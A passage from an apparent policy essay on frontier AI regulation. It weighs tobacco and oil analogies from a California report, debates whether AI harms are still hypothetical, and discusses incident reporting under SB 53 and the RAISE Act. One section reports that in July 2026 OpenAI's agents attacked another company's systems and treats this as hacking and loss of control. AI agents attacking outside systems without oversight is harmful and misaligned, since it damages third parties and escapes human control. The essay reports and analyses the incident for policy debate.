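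The California report uses tobacco and oil to support that recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues argue that tobacco companies drowned out independent research, and that a weak federal warning then displaced stronger state proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packs. On oil, they describe a report that the American Petroleum Institute commissioned from the Stanford Research Institute in 1968. It warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. They argue that independent assessments of such risks could have helped governments act earlier.

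The California report by Bommasani and colleagues overstates the oil companies' internal evidence from the 1960s to the 1980s by calling it "conclusive". Exxon's own scientists did not expect human-caused warming to be detectable until about 2000. The companies had good reason to take the danger seriously much earlier, but they did not have conclusive proof. This matters for AI because a regulator may also receive a credible projection long before anyone can confirm it.

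Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies, or that AI will follow the same course. They note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety plans, but say it is too early to know whether the companies will honor these commitments. They also point out that a country can regulate its own cigarette market fairly effectively and that individuals can reduce their risk by not smoking. People cannot avoid AI's effects on society so easily, which strengthens the case for early action whatever the companies' motives.

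### The 2026 incidents as evidence

Lofgren's description of the dangers behind SB 1047 as hypothetical was largely fair in August 2024. It became less accurate in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. The international review had listed AI-assisted hacking and loss of control among the dangers for which evidence was unclear but growing, and it defined loss of control as models operating harmfully without direct human oversight. The attack is an observed example of hacking and seems to fit the definition of loss of control as well.

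The attack does not show that AI can cause mass casualties, and it provides no evidence about biological weapons. The only cyberattacks SB 1047 covered were very damaging ones on critical infrastructure. Opponents can therefore still argue that the disasters the bill was written to prevent have not happened. But if they keep calling all serious harm from frontier AI hypothetical, they will meet the fourth test by repeating a claim after the facts have contradicted it.

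OpenAI publicly acknowledged the attack, in contrast to the tobacco companies' secrecy, but this is only modest evidence of openness. An attack on another company is difficult to hide because the victim may discover it and make it public. Reporting a serious failure that nobody outside the company could have detected would be stronger evidence.

Company disclosures are also a poor guide to how often such failures occur. A company that reports five incidents may be monitoring its systems more carefully than one that reports none. Without a common duty to report, the more open company may suffer more damage to its reputation, which gives the others a reason to stay silent. The reporting duties in SB 53 and, from 2027, the RAISE Act should reduce that problem.
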